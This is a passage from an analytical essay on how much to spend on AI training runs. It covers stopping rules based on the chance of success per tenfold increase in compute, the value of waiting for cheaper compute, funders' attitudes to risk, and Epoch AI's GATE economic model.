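Both papers also show that a firm should never abandon a worthwhile project while its completion rate is rising. That rate is a chance per dollar, so the rule does not apply directly to h, which rises from level to level over most of Cotra's distribution. In the reconstruction, above 10^27 FLOP, h rises by less than half from one level to the next while the price rises tenfold. The chance per dollar therefore falls by more than 80% at each step, so giving up can be right even while h is rising.

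### A firm's limit and society's

If transformative AI is worth $100 trillion to society and h is 5%, society's stopping point is $5 trillion. A firm that captures a twentieth of the value has a V of $5 trillion and stops at $250 billion. The two stopping points are 1.3 tenfold increases apart, which corresponds to about 6.5 percentage points of success probability. If the firm's $250 billion run failed, a $2.2 trillion run would still have an expected profit of $2.5 trillion for society, but an expected loss of about $1.9 trillion for the firm.

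These figures also allow the calculation that Cotra described but didn't carry out. She expected a single run to cost about $100 billion in 2040. With an h of 5%, that run breaks even for a firm whose V is $2 trillion. With the 6.5% that her own distribution gives for the step from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, it breaks even at $1.5 trillion. V can be this low because the expected payoff has to cover only the one run, not the whole project, which she thought would cost two to ten times as much. If the payoff had to cover a $500 billion project, V would have to be five times as high.

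Competition lowers a firm's V further. In Kamien and Schwartz's model, whoever finishes first takes the whole reward, so the firm multiplies its reward by the chance that no rival has finished already. If the firm with a V of $5 trillion thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival will finish first, its V drops to $3 trillion and its stopping point falls from $250 billion to $150 billion. A firm may therefore decline a project that it would have funded if it had no rivals.

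If others will keep spending anyway, an extra dollar from an outside donor or government mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of that dollar as pB/(R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is everyone's current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y. For fusion, he assumes $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then brings society about $22. The inputs are rough guesses, and he takes the result as a reason to make a more careful estimate.

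### What a wrong estimate costs

V is very hard to estimate, but a large disagreement about it has a limited effect on the chance of success. Suppose two advisers agree that h is 5%, but their estimates of V differ by a factor of ten. Their stopping points are one tenfold increase apart, so the total chance of success differs by about five percentage points. If one thinks transformative AI is worth $10 trillion and the other $1,000 trillion, their stopping points are two tenfold increases apart, and the chance of success differs by roughly ten percentage points.

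The effect on the money is much larger, and overestimating V tenfold costs about six times as much as underestimating it tenfold. Suppose the true V is $100 trillion, and each funder works up in tenfold steps to the most profitable size for the V they believe in. A funder who believes V is $10 trillion stops after a $220 billion run and misses a $2.2 trillion run. That larger run has a 5% chance of gaining V, which is worth $5 trillion, so its expected profit is $2.8 trillion. A funder who believes V is $1,000 trillion goes on to a $22 trillion run, which has the same 5% chance and so an expected loss of about $17 trillion.

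With tenfold steps, all the earlier failed runs together add only about 11% to the cost of the last run. A funder should count this money only when deciding whether to begin, because it is already spent by the time they decide on the next run.

With an h of 5% and a V of $100 trillion, runs of $5 billion, $50 billion, $500 billion and $5 trillion together have an 18.5% chance of success and an expected profit of about $13.8 trillion. All of that expected profit comes from the first three runs. The $5 trillion run accounts for nine tenths of the spending and only breaks even.

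Tenfold steps are convenient for counting but wasteful as a plan. If each run costs b times the one before, all runs up to and including the last cost b/(b − 1) times the last one. The successful run also overshoots the true requirement, on average by a factor of (b − 1)/ln b if the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two gives average total spending of b/ln b times what the smallest sufficient run would have cost:

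- 2.9 times for doublings
- 2.7 times for steps of 2.7, which is the minimum
- 4.3 times for tenfold steps

Smaller steps waste less money on overshooting but more on repeated failures. This comparison assumes that every run starts from scratch. It also ignores the time that extra runs take, which is a reason to prefer larger steps. The calculation for a smaller step must use that step's smaller chance of success. A doubling has 30% of a tenfold increase's chance of success, so a funder who doubles each time and judges each run alone stops at 0.3 hV.

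### Steps that pay only together

A funder who judges each run alone may stop too soon. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of stopping, gives a simple example in which a player can collect 1 by stopping now, 0 by stopping at the next stage, or 2 by stopping at the one after. Someone who looks only one stage ahead sees the payoff fall from 1 to 0, stops, and never reaches the 2. Looking one stage ahead can make someone stop too early but not continue too long, because if the next stage alone is worth its cost, continuing is right whatever comes later. In a problem with a fixed last stage, looking one stage ahead is enough if an unfavourable next stage always means that every later stage is unfavourable too.

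For training runs, the exception requires a jump in h. Suppose V is $5 trillion and a $100 billion run has a 1% chance of success. Its expected payoff is $50 billion, half its cost. If it fails, however, a $1 trillion run has a 40% chance, with an expected payoff of $2 trillion and a profit of $1 trillion. The expected profit of the pair is

−$100 billion + 1% × $5 trillion + 99% × $1 trillion = $940 billion

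Going straight to the $1 trillion run gives a 40.6% chance of success and an expected profit of $1.03 trillion, which is better than doing both runs. A funder who can see both steps should therefore pay for the small run first only if the developer must do it to learn how to manage the large one or to persuade lenders to pay for it.

The jump in h also has to be more than tenfold for a profitable run to follow an unprofitable one, because the price rises tenfold. In the reconstruction of Cotra's distribution, h climbs gradually and never gets far above 14%. Even with Kokotajlo's probabilities, if they are spread evenly over his twelve levels, h rises only from 30% to 43% at the final step. With either distribution, a funder can safely judge one tenfold increase at a time. Expecting such a jump would take specific knowledge, such as good reason to think that one method works at a known scale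 and that nothing cheaper does.

The freedom to stop also changes how a funder should value a whole programme of runs. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives the example of a project that pays $2.80 when completed. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second phase is needed, which costs $4. The average cost of finishing is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the firm can abandon the project if it needs the second phase, which makes the project worth 0.5 × $2.80 − $1, or 40 cents.

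The same reasoning applies more strongly to training compute because the possible costs are so far apart. Suppose V is $100 trillion, and there is a 5% chance that $100 billion is enough and a 95% chance that at least $1,000 trillion is needed. The average requirement is then at least $950 trillion, more than nine times V. If the funder knew that the requirement was $950 trillion, the project would be worthless. But because the requirement is uncertain, the funder can try the $100 billion run, with an expected profit of $4.9 trillion, and stop if it fails. Grossman and Shapiro prove more generally that, for a firm indifferent to risk, a project of unknown difficulty is worth more than one with the same average difficulty known in advance. They add that still more uncertainty can be harmful, because the firm may find out later that the project is hopeless.

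V is also uncertain, and the firm may learn something about it from a run. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models projects whose benefit becomes clearer as the work goes on. In the model, it can be right to proceed even if the expected benefit before costs is zero, provided the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. This is because the firm can quit if it learns that the benefit is too low. From a training run that falls short of transformative AI, the firm may still learn how much customers will pay for the resulting model's capabilities, so the run is worth somewhat more than hV.

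### Losses too large for the funder

The rule hV > K also assumes that a funder cares only about the average result. Suppose someone with $1 trillion can pay $500 billion for a 5% chance of $20 trillion. The expected payoff is $1 trillion, twice the cost. However, there is a 95% chance of losing half of everything. Economists often describe dislike of such losses with logarithmic utility, under which halving a person's wealth does as much harm as doubling it does good. The expected change in utility is

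0.95 × ln(0.5) + 0.05 × ln(20.5) = −0.66 + 0.15 = −0.51

The funder should refuse. Accepting would be as bad as losing about $400 billion for certain.

The same run would be acceptable to a funder with about $8 trillion or more. Ten funders with $1 trillion each could also share it, since each would then risk $50 billion for a 5% chance of $2 trillion. In Pindyck's view, investors can diversify away most of the risk that a project turns out to be technically difficult, because its difficulty has little to do with the state of the economy. Across many unrelated projects, good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. A large company's shareholders therefore have good reason to ignore the risk of a $1 billion run, but this reasoning doesn't extend well to a $5 trillion run, which would take about a fifth of a year's US output and leave few others to share the loss. Success also wouldn't be independent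 of the economy, because transformative AI by definition changes the economy's growth rate.

There is less risk if the benefits arrive in parts. The funder who refuses a 5% chance of $20 trillion should accept a certain $1 trillion at the same price, although both have the same expected payoff. In reply to readers' questions, Cotton-Barratt agreed that success often isn't all or nothing. In a later essay in the series, he considers a field with many separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single solution dwarfs the rest. Each doubling of effort then solves problems of about the same total value, even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In one of his examples, researchers work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before.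 As total effort grows from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on an extra unit falls to about a quarter of its initial value, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

Training compute would work this way if AI systems took over different kinds of work at different scales. In that case, h would be the share of V that a tenfold increase adds, and hV would still be the stopping point. A cautious funder could spend much closer to that limit, because most runs would pay something. The approximation is least reliable for a technology that has barely started to pay off or has already delivered most of its value.

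### Too little compute or the wrong design

A failed run is evidence that the problem needs more compute, but the developer may also have trained the wrong kind of model. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies a solver who can't tell these explanations apart. The problem is either easy or hard. The solver can spend resources to come up with a new approach, but can't observe whether it is valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, which tends to come sooner if the problem is easy. Wu mentions a computer scientist who is trying to build artificial general intelligence and doesn't know which architecture to use or at what scale it would work.

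If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. If not, the solver should sometimes go back to an approach that has already failed. When a second approach fails after the first, the problem looks harder, and on a hard problem even a valid approach often fails for a long time. The first approach therefore looks more likely to be valid than it did when the solver dropped it. In one of Wu's numerical examples, three quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and success comes twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then splits effort equally between them until 2.25 before starting a third. With every new approach, the solver should put more work into all the existing ones before looking for another.

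If a "hard" problem is one that is impossible to solve, the solver should give up on new approaches after a finite number, but if it is only slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking. In the slow case, as failures accumulate, the most likely explanation becomes that every approach so far was flawed, and the failure of a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is.

Wu's solver pays for new approaches and loses by waiting, but the work itself is free. The model therefore has no equivalent of a run that costs ten times as much as the last, and it can't be used to find a stopping point for spending. It does give a reason to compare a larger run with other uses of the money. After a $100 billion run fails, $1 trillion pays for one run ten times larger or for ten runs of the old size with different designs. If h is 5%, the ten designs have better odds as long as each has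 more than about a 0.5% chance of working and their chances are independent. In Wu's model they aren't independent, because each failure makes the problem look harder and lowers the odds for the next design. The first design would then need a somewhat higher chance than 0.5%, but that is still a low requirement for a developer with plausible new ideas.

Wu shows that an entrepreneur who bears the whole cost of finding new approaches but shares the reward with an investor spends too long on each approach and so tries too few. A firm that captures a twentieth of the value of transformative AI is in a similar position. It stops at a smaller training run than would be best for society, and before reaching that size it has too little incentive to try other designs.

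## Paying for scale now or waiting for cheaper compute

Chips become cheaper and training methods improve, so a funder who waits long enough can get ten times the effective compute for the price of the last run. The rule K* = hV leaves out this option and counts the increase as available only at ten times the price. Paying ten times as much today buys the same chance of success a year or two sooner, so the payoff from spending now is the value of that time, usually a small part of the whole prize.

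### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI measures hardware progress by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then grew at an annual rate of roughly 100% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Another Epoch AI estimate is 35% a year, so 1.4 times a year is a fair round figure.

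Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The usual estimate, a threefold improvement per year, comes from a 2024 study of past language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a higher estimate of four- to eightfold from Meta's LLaMA models, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60-fold. A common method tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. With so few models, this can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

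A funder deciding whether to wait should probably use a number near the bottom of this range. The estimates describe the falling cost of reaching levels that some model has already reached, which can be done cheaply by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT for 3% of the training compute. This method doesn't help in reaching a level that no model has reached. Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so the cost of a given amount of effective compute falls about fourfold a year.

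Cotra expected it to fall much more slowly. The next table breaks down the two growth rates in Crox's comparison, the one Cotra and Davidson assumed and the one Epoch AI measured. Astral Codex Ten reports the totals and the algorithmic rates. The split of the rest between spending and cheaper chips is calculated from Cotra's 2.5-year halving time for the price of compute and from the hardware rate of 1.4.

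| Source of growth | Assumed, per year | Measured, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets and longer runs | 2.1× | 2.6× |
| Cheaper chips | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Waiting brings gains only from the last two sources. Their combined growth is a factor of 1.7 a year on the assumed figures, so a tenfold increase from waiting alone takes more than four years, compared with about 1.6 years on the measured figures.

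In the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Scott Alexander thinks that relying on this benchmark instead led her to underestimate progress. Later research found that the rate of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

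Developers have been paying for scale rather than waiting for cheaper compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, the training compute of leading language models was growing fivefold a year and their training costs 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute.

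### The break-even rule with waiting

Let T be the number of years in which the cost of a given run falls to a tenth, and let r be the yearly discount rate. A run today is worth hV − K on average. The same run in T years will cost K/10, so it is worth (hV − K/10)e^(−rT) today. Paying now is better if

hV(1 − e^(−rT)) > K − (K/10)e^(−rT)

Paying now brings the expected payoff, hV, forward by T years but costs more than waiting. If costs fall fourfold a year, T is the time they take to fall tenfold, ln 10/ln 4, or about 1.7 years. With a discount rate of 5%, getting the payoff earlier is worth 0.080hV and the extra cost is 0.908K, where K is the cost today. Paying now is therefore worthwhile only up to a cost of about 0.09hV. If h is 5% and V is $100 trillion, the option to wait lowers the limit from $5 trillion to about $440 billion.

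The next table gives the stopping point as a share of hV for other rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | T | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (cheaper chips only) | 6.8 years | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 2.65× (algorithms improve 1.9×) | 2.4 years | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 4× (algorithms improve about 3×) | 1.7 years | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 14× (algorithms improve 10×) | 0.9 years | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

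The discount rate seems to matter a great deal here only because the table holds V fixed. Suppose instead that success brings $5 trillion a year forever. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth $100 trillion and the stopping point is $440 billion. At 10%, it is worth only $50 trillion, but delay removes a larger share of that value, so the stopping point is still about $420 billion. Both stopping points are close to the benefits the funder can expect to lose by waiting, which are a 5% chance of $5 trillion a year for 1.7 years.

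A funder can also choose a date in between. If costs fall steadily at a rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, the best moment to run is when the cost has come down to

K = hV × r/(r + g)

For a fourfold yearly gain, g is 1.39 and this is 0.035hV, or $174 billion in the example. The run that costs $440 billion today is worth an average of about $4.56 trillion if done either immediately or in 20 months, but $4.67 trillion if done in eight months.

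A funder who follows the formula never pays more than $174 billion for a run, but can still fund larger runs by waiting. As long as h and the rate of progress stay constant, the next tenfold increase in compute becomes available at the same price every 20 months.

### Waiting with a fixed budget

Astronomers worked out a version of this argument for long computations in the 1990s. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assume that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A researcher with a fixed budget should then immediately start any calculation that would take less than 26 months. For a calculation that would take N months on today's machine, where N is more than 26, the best delay is

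26 × ln(N/26) months

A job that would take 41 months on a current computer finishes soonest if the researcher waits a year, buys a new computer and runs the job on it for 26 months, which saves about three months. Those 26 months are also how long computers take to become e (about 2.7) times faster.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. A developer with a fixed sum and a deadline can start later to get better chips, but then has less time to use them. The compute a run delivers is proportional to e^(gS) × (D − S), where g is the yearly growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, S is the start and D is the deadline. This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, so a developer who trains for longer will have less compute by the deadline than one who starts 1/g years before it. With the hardware trend of the time, this limit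 was 3.6 years, and adding algorithmic progress to g reduced it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, using newer estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold.

Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers who want training compute to keep growing at the same pace will then have to add chips instead of training for longer.

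The formula from 1999 also shows what a developer can get without spending more. Suppose its chips finish the current run in 8.6 months. A run ten times larger would take them 86 months, or more than seven years. If the developer waits 20 months, replaces the chips for the same money and uses the new algorithms, it can train the larger model in 8.6 months and finish about 28 months from now. Neither calculation includes the value of the result, so neither shows whether the developer should pay for the larger run immediately. Sevilla and colleagues also note that their limit doesn't apply to a developer who rents a small share of the available chips. Such a developer should wait almost until the deadline, then train briefly on a very large number of chips.

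### Progress that depends on large runs

Waiting works less well if algorithms improve only because someone keeps training larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of these saved little compute, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. The large exception was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Within the range of the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, it reaches 352-fold. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute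 at larger scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts these results into rates. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for developers whose runs grew with the industry's, doubling every 7 months. For anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. The slower rate is a 1.9-fold gain per year. Combined with cheaper chips, it cuts costs 2.65-fold a year, which raises the stopping point in the example from $440 billion to about $610 billion.

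Even 13 months may be optimistic, since nearly all the gain at fixed scale came from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate depends on the starting point. Transformers that use only part of the network for each word gain efficiency at 63% a year relative to the LSTM as developers scale them up. By their estimate, though, these models stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. A funder who already has the best current design can't benefit from its growing lead over an obsolete one. The benefit of waiting depends on how much better the next designs will be, and small experiments may not reveal which of them work well at scale.

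This evidence is also limited because it comes from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI describes the extrapolation to 10^23 as heroic. It also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that depend on scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

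The best choice may differ between a single firm and society as a whole. A firm can let its competitors pay for the large runs that reveal which methods work, then adopt those methods. If every firm waits, nobody discovers which methods work. In the extreme case where only chips improve, a tenfold fall in cost takes 6.8 years, and society's stopping point rises to about $1.6 trillion.

### Rivals, customers and construction time

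A firm that waits may also lose the prize. Let q be the chance that a rival makes a run of the same size during the wait. If that happens, the firm has nothing left to gain from a run of that size, because the rival has either succeeded and taken the prize or failed and shown that the run isn't worth making. The corrected rule still applies, with (1 − q)e^(−rT) in place of e^(−rT).

For a firm that would capture a twentieth of $100 trillion, hV is again $250 billion. If costs fall fourfold a year and the firm has no rival, it should pay at most $22 billion now. That limit rises to $71 billion if q is 20%, and to about $140 billion if q is 50%. A firm certain that a rival will otherwise get there first should pay up to the full $250 billion. Rivalry makes waiting less attractive, even though the chance that a rival has already won lowers the value of the prize. Society gains whoever succeeds,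 so rivalry alone gives it no reason to hurry.

A large model can also earn money before a cheaper equivalent exists, even if it isn't transformative. That revenue belongs on the left side of the rule. If it covers half the cost of the run within the 20 months, the stopping point in the $100 trillion example more than doubles, from $440 billion to nearly $1 trillion. If it covers about 91%, the run is worth making now even if the model has no chance of transforming the economy.

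Construction time has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre two to three years, and building a new chip factory four to five. If a project ten times more expensive takes a year longer, paying for it now saves only eight of the 20 months. The stopping point then falls to about $170 billion, assuming the funder pays at the start. Developers can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

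### From chance per tenfold increase to chance per year

If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a year brings log₁₀ G tenfold increases, and the yearly chance of success is

1 − (1 − h)^(log₁₀ G)

With an h of 5%, the chance per year is 2.8% at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson assumed and 5.1% at the rate Epoch AI measured. Two people who agree on how much compute is required can therefore still differ almost twofold on next year's odds if they use different growth rates.

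Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the online forum LessWrong, expects AI's yearly chance of crossing a transformative threshold to fall if it hasn't crossed one by the time scaling slows in 2027 to 2029. In his 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimates that the power of the computer systems used for the largest training runs grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year, mostly because developers spend more. He argues that budgets can't keep growing this fast beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, growth would drop to the 1.4 times a year that cheaper hardware provides. On his figures, training compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

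How much lower depends on algorithms, as this calculation from his growth rates shows.

| Situation | Growth in effective compute | Yearly chance, h = 5% | Yearly chance, h = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets still growing, algorithms 3× | 10.7× | 5.1% | 15% |
| Budgets flat, algorithms 3× | 4.2× | 3.1% | 10% |
| Budgets flat, algorithms 1.9× | 2.65× | 2.1% | 7% |
| Budgets flat, algorithms unchanged | 1.4× | 0.7% | 2% |

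Growth in training compute slows almost fourfold, but the yearly chance falls by only about 40% if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. One commenter on the essay guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, in which case the odds would drop gradually. Another commenter estimated future compute growth from chip production instead of budgets and got 1.56 times a year instead of 1.4, partly because chip designers would have to cut their profit margins once demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing those margins would save less than three of the 22 years.

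In a later essay, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov expects a first slowdown from 2028 and a stronger one from 2032, as a shortage of chip-making machines limits new production and old chips go out of use. He gives a 50% chance that AI progress will have become explosively fast by 2032. If it hasn't, he expects slow-learning AI systems to run a growing robot industry, which could expand compute production a thousandfold by about 2050. On this view, the yearly odds fall in the 2030s and later recover.

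In these conversions, all of the chance comes from effective compute. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* also considers how long people have been trying to build human-level AI and how many researchers are working on it. If some of the chance comes from years of work or the number of researchers, that part keeps accumulating while budgets are flat, and a slowdown in compute lowers the yearly odds by less than the table suggests.

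## Economic models of how much to invest

V, the value of success, is about as uncertain as h. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, is the most detailed attempt to work out the best level of spending without assuming a value for V.

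### From investment to output

In GATE, a single imaginary planner makes every decision. The planner divides world output, initially about $110 trillion a year, between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner tries to maximise people's total well-being over all future years, discounting the future at 5% a year and giving less weight to an extra dollar as people get richer.

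The first three kinds of investment increase effective compute. Buying chips quickly is expensive because factories take years to build. With the default settings, adding chips fast enough to double the stock in a year costs ten times their normal price. Research also has steeply diminishing returns, so spending ten times as much on it makes chips or algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. All progress comes from research the planner pays for, so compute doesn't become cheaper if the planner waits.

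The planner uses some of this compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Training determines which tasks the systems can do, and running them supplies "digital workers" to do those tasks. Using more compute on each task also lets a system do harder tasks, but the gain is equivalent to at most about 300 times more training compute.

Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, including this adjustment. Let T be the level at which AI can do every task in the economy, and let Δ be the number of tenfold increases between the first new automation and T. Within that range, the share of tasks that AI can do is

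f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

The share stays at 10%, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, below the range and is 100% above it. Epoch AI sets T at 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, and bases both on Cotra's report. Her figures assume 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, GATE's default corresponds to about 10^39 FLOP on her scale, well above her median for transformative AI. However, GATE's threshold is for automating every task, including physical ones, which is a more demanding goal.

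The default Δ is 55% of the distance from the largest run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) to T, or about 5.9 tenfold increases. Each increase automates another 15% of tasks.

Output grows more slowly than the number of digital workers because tasks depend on one another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. With unlimited digital workers and a fixed stock of ordinary capital, output would be (1 − f)^(−1.65) times its level without automation if displaced workers could move freely to the remaining tasks, and 1/(1 − f) times that level if they couldn't move at all. The next table applies these formulas, which follow from GATE's default settings.

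| Effective compute, adjusted (FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can do | Highest output, workers move freely | Highest output, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30.6 | 10% | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10^31.6 | 25% | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 10^32.6 | 40% | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| 10^33.6 | 55% | 3.8× | 2.2× |
| 10^34.6 | 71% | 7.5× | 3.4× |
| 10^35.6 | 86% | 25× | 7× |

The planner reinvests part of the extra output in AI, which leads to more automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

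### The $25 trillion result

The planner's best AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data centre project. They explain that the figure is so large because employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI if it could do all the work.

A simple calculation shows how investing $25 trillion now could pay off. Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and is ten years away. At a discount rate of 5%, having it one year earlier is worth about $30 trillion today. The investment is therefore worthwhile if it brings full automation forward by at least ten months.

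The same income stream, $50 trillion a year forever, gives a V of $1,000 trillion when discounted at 5%. With an h of 5%, the stopping point for one run is $50 trillion, or about $4.4 trillion if costs fall fourfold a year and the funder can wait. The planner's $25 trillion lies between these figures, but it covers a whole year of AI investment, including research and the chips that run finished systems.

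Labour income is only a rough guide to V. If AI did the same work as people do now, its owners would gain the wages that workers lost, and society would gain little overall. Society gains when output rises, and the table suggests that the extra output could be worth far more than $50 trillion a year. The companies that sell AI might keep much less than $50 trillion, because competition would push the price of automated work down towards the cost of the compute.

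Epoch AI doesn't present these numbers as a forecast. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, put initial AI spending at 20% of world output and called this unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho also call the default growth rate of 23% for 2027 unrealistic. Their possible reasons why investors spend so much less than the planner include fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and conformism. They say they can't identify the main reason, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The fiftyfold gap between the model and investors' behaviour is also evidence against the model.

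### Uncertainty about how far automation can go

In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task requires. An optional add-on replaces this knowledge with a list of possible automation functions, f₁ to f_N, and a probability G for each. All the functions follow the same line at first, but each levels off at its own ceiling, except for one that continues to full automation. The planner chooses the plan with the highest average well-being:

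G(f₁) × U(plan, f₁) + … + G(f_N) × U(plan, f_N)

Here U is the total discounted well-being that the plan produces if that function is the true one. When automation passes a function's ceiling, the planner rules that function out, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and chooses a new plan. The planner allows for such revisions from the beginning.

In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors initially assign a 50% chance that automation can't go beyond half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it has no limit. Once automation passes 50%, the paper's rule raises the last two probabilities to 60% and 40%. The documentation gives 55% and 45% because it splits the eliminated 50% equally between them instead of proportionally. Once automation passes 80%, investors are certain that full automation is possible.

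Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%. Together with an add-on for research benefits, this lowered initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or from $25 trillion to about $16 trillion. Uncertainty lowers investment because it reduces the average return and because the planner dislikes risk. Even in the pessimistic case, going from 10% to 30% automation could raise output by about half, according to the formula for workers who move freely.

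This uncertainty is much milder than not knowing the compute requirement. The planner still knows how much compute it takes to reach each ceiling, and can learn whether automation continues by going slightly beyond it. The true function is also always the most optimistic one on the list, so the planner never has to decide whether to pay for another tenfold increase after one that achieved nothing. The drop from 24% to 15% therefore probably understates how much a planner with Cotra's uncertainty would cut back.

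The add-on for research benefits represents knowledge that spreads to competitors, which gives firms less reason to pay for research. It divides research spending by a constant before calculating progress. Potlogea and Ho set the constant to 10, so $10 billion of research achieves what $1 billion would otherwise. On its own, the add-on barely changed the model's investment for 2025, probably in part because returns diminish so steeply that a tenfold cut in research slows progress by only about 28%.

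The add-on affects only research and leaves the planner with all the benefits of automation. A firm would keep only part of those benefits, so this result doesn't mean that private firms would invest almost as much as society should.

A third add-on prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three active, the economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation.

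### Payment in instalments

Gradual automation helps explain why the planner keeps investing despite uncertainty. If wages are spread evenly across tasks, each tenfold increase above 10^30.6 FLOP automates work that costs employers $7.6 trillion a year, which has a present value of about $150 trillion at a 5% discount rate. Output from one increase can help pay for the next, and each success shows that scaling still works.

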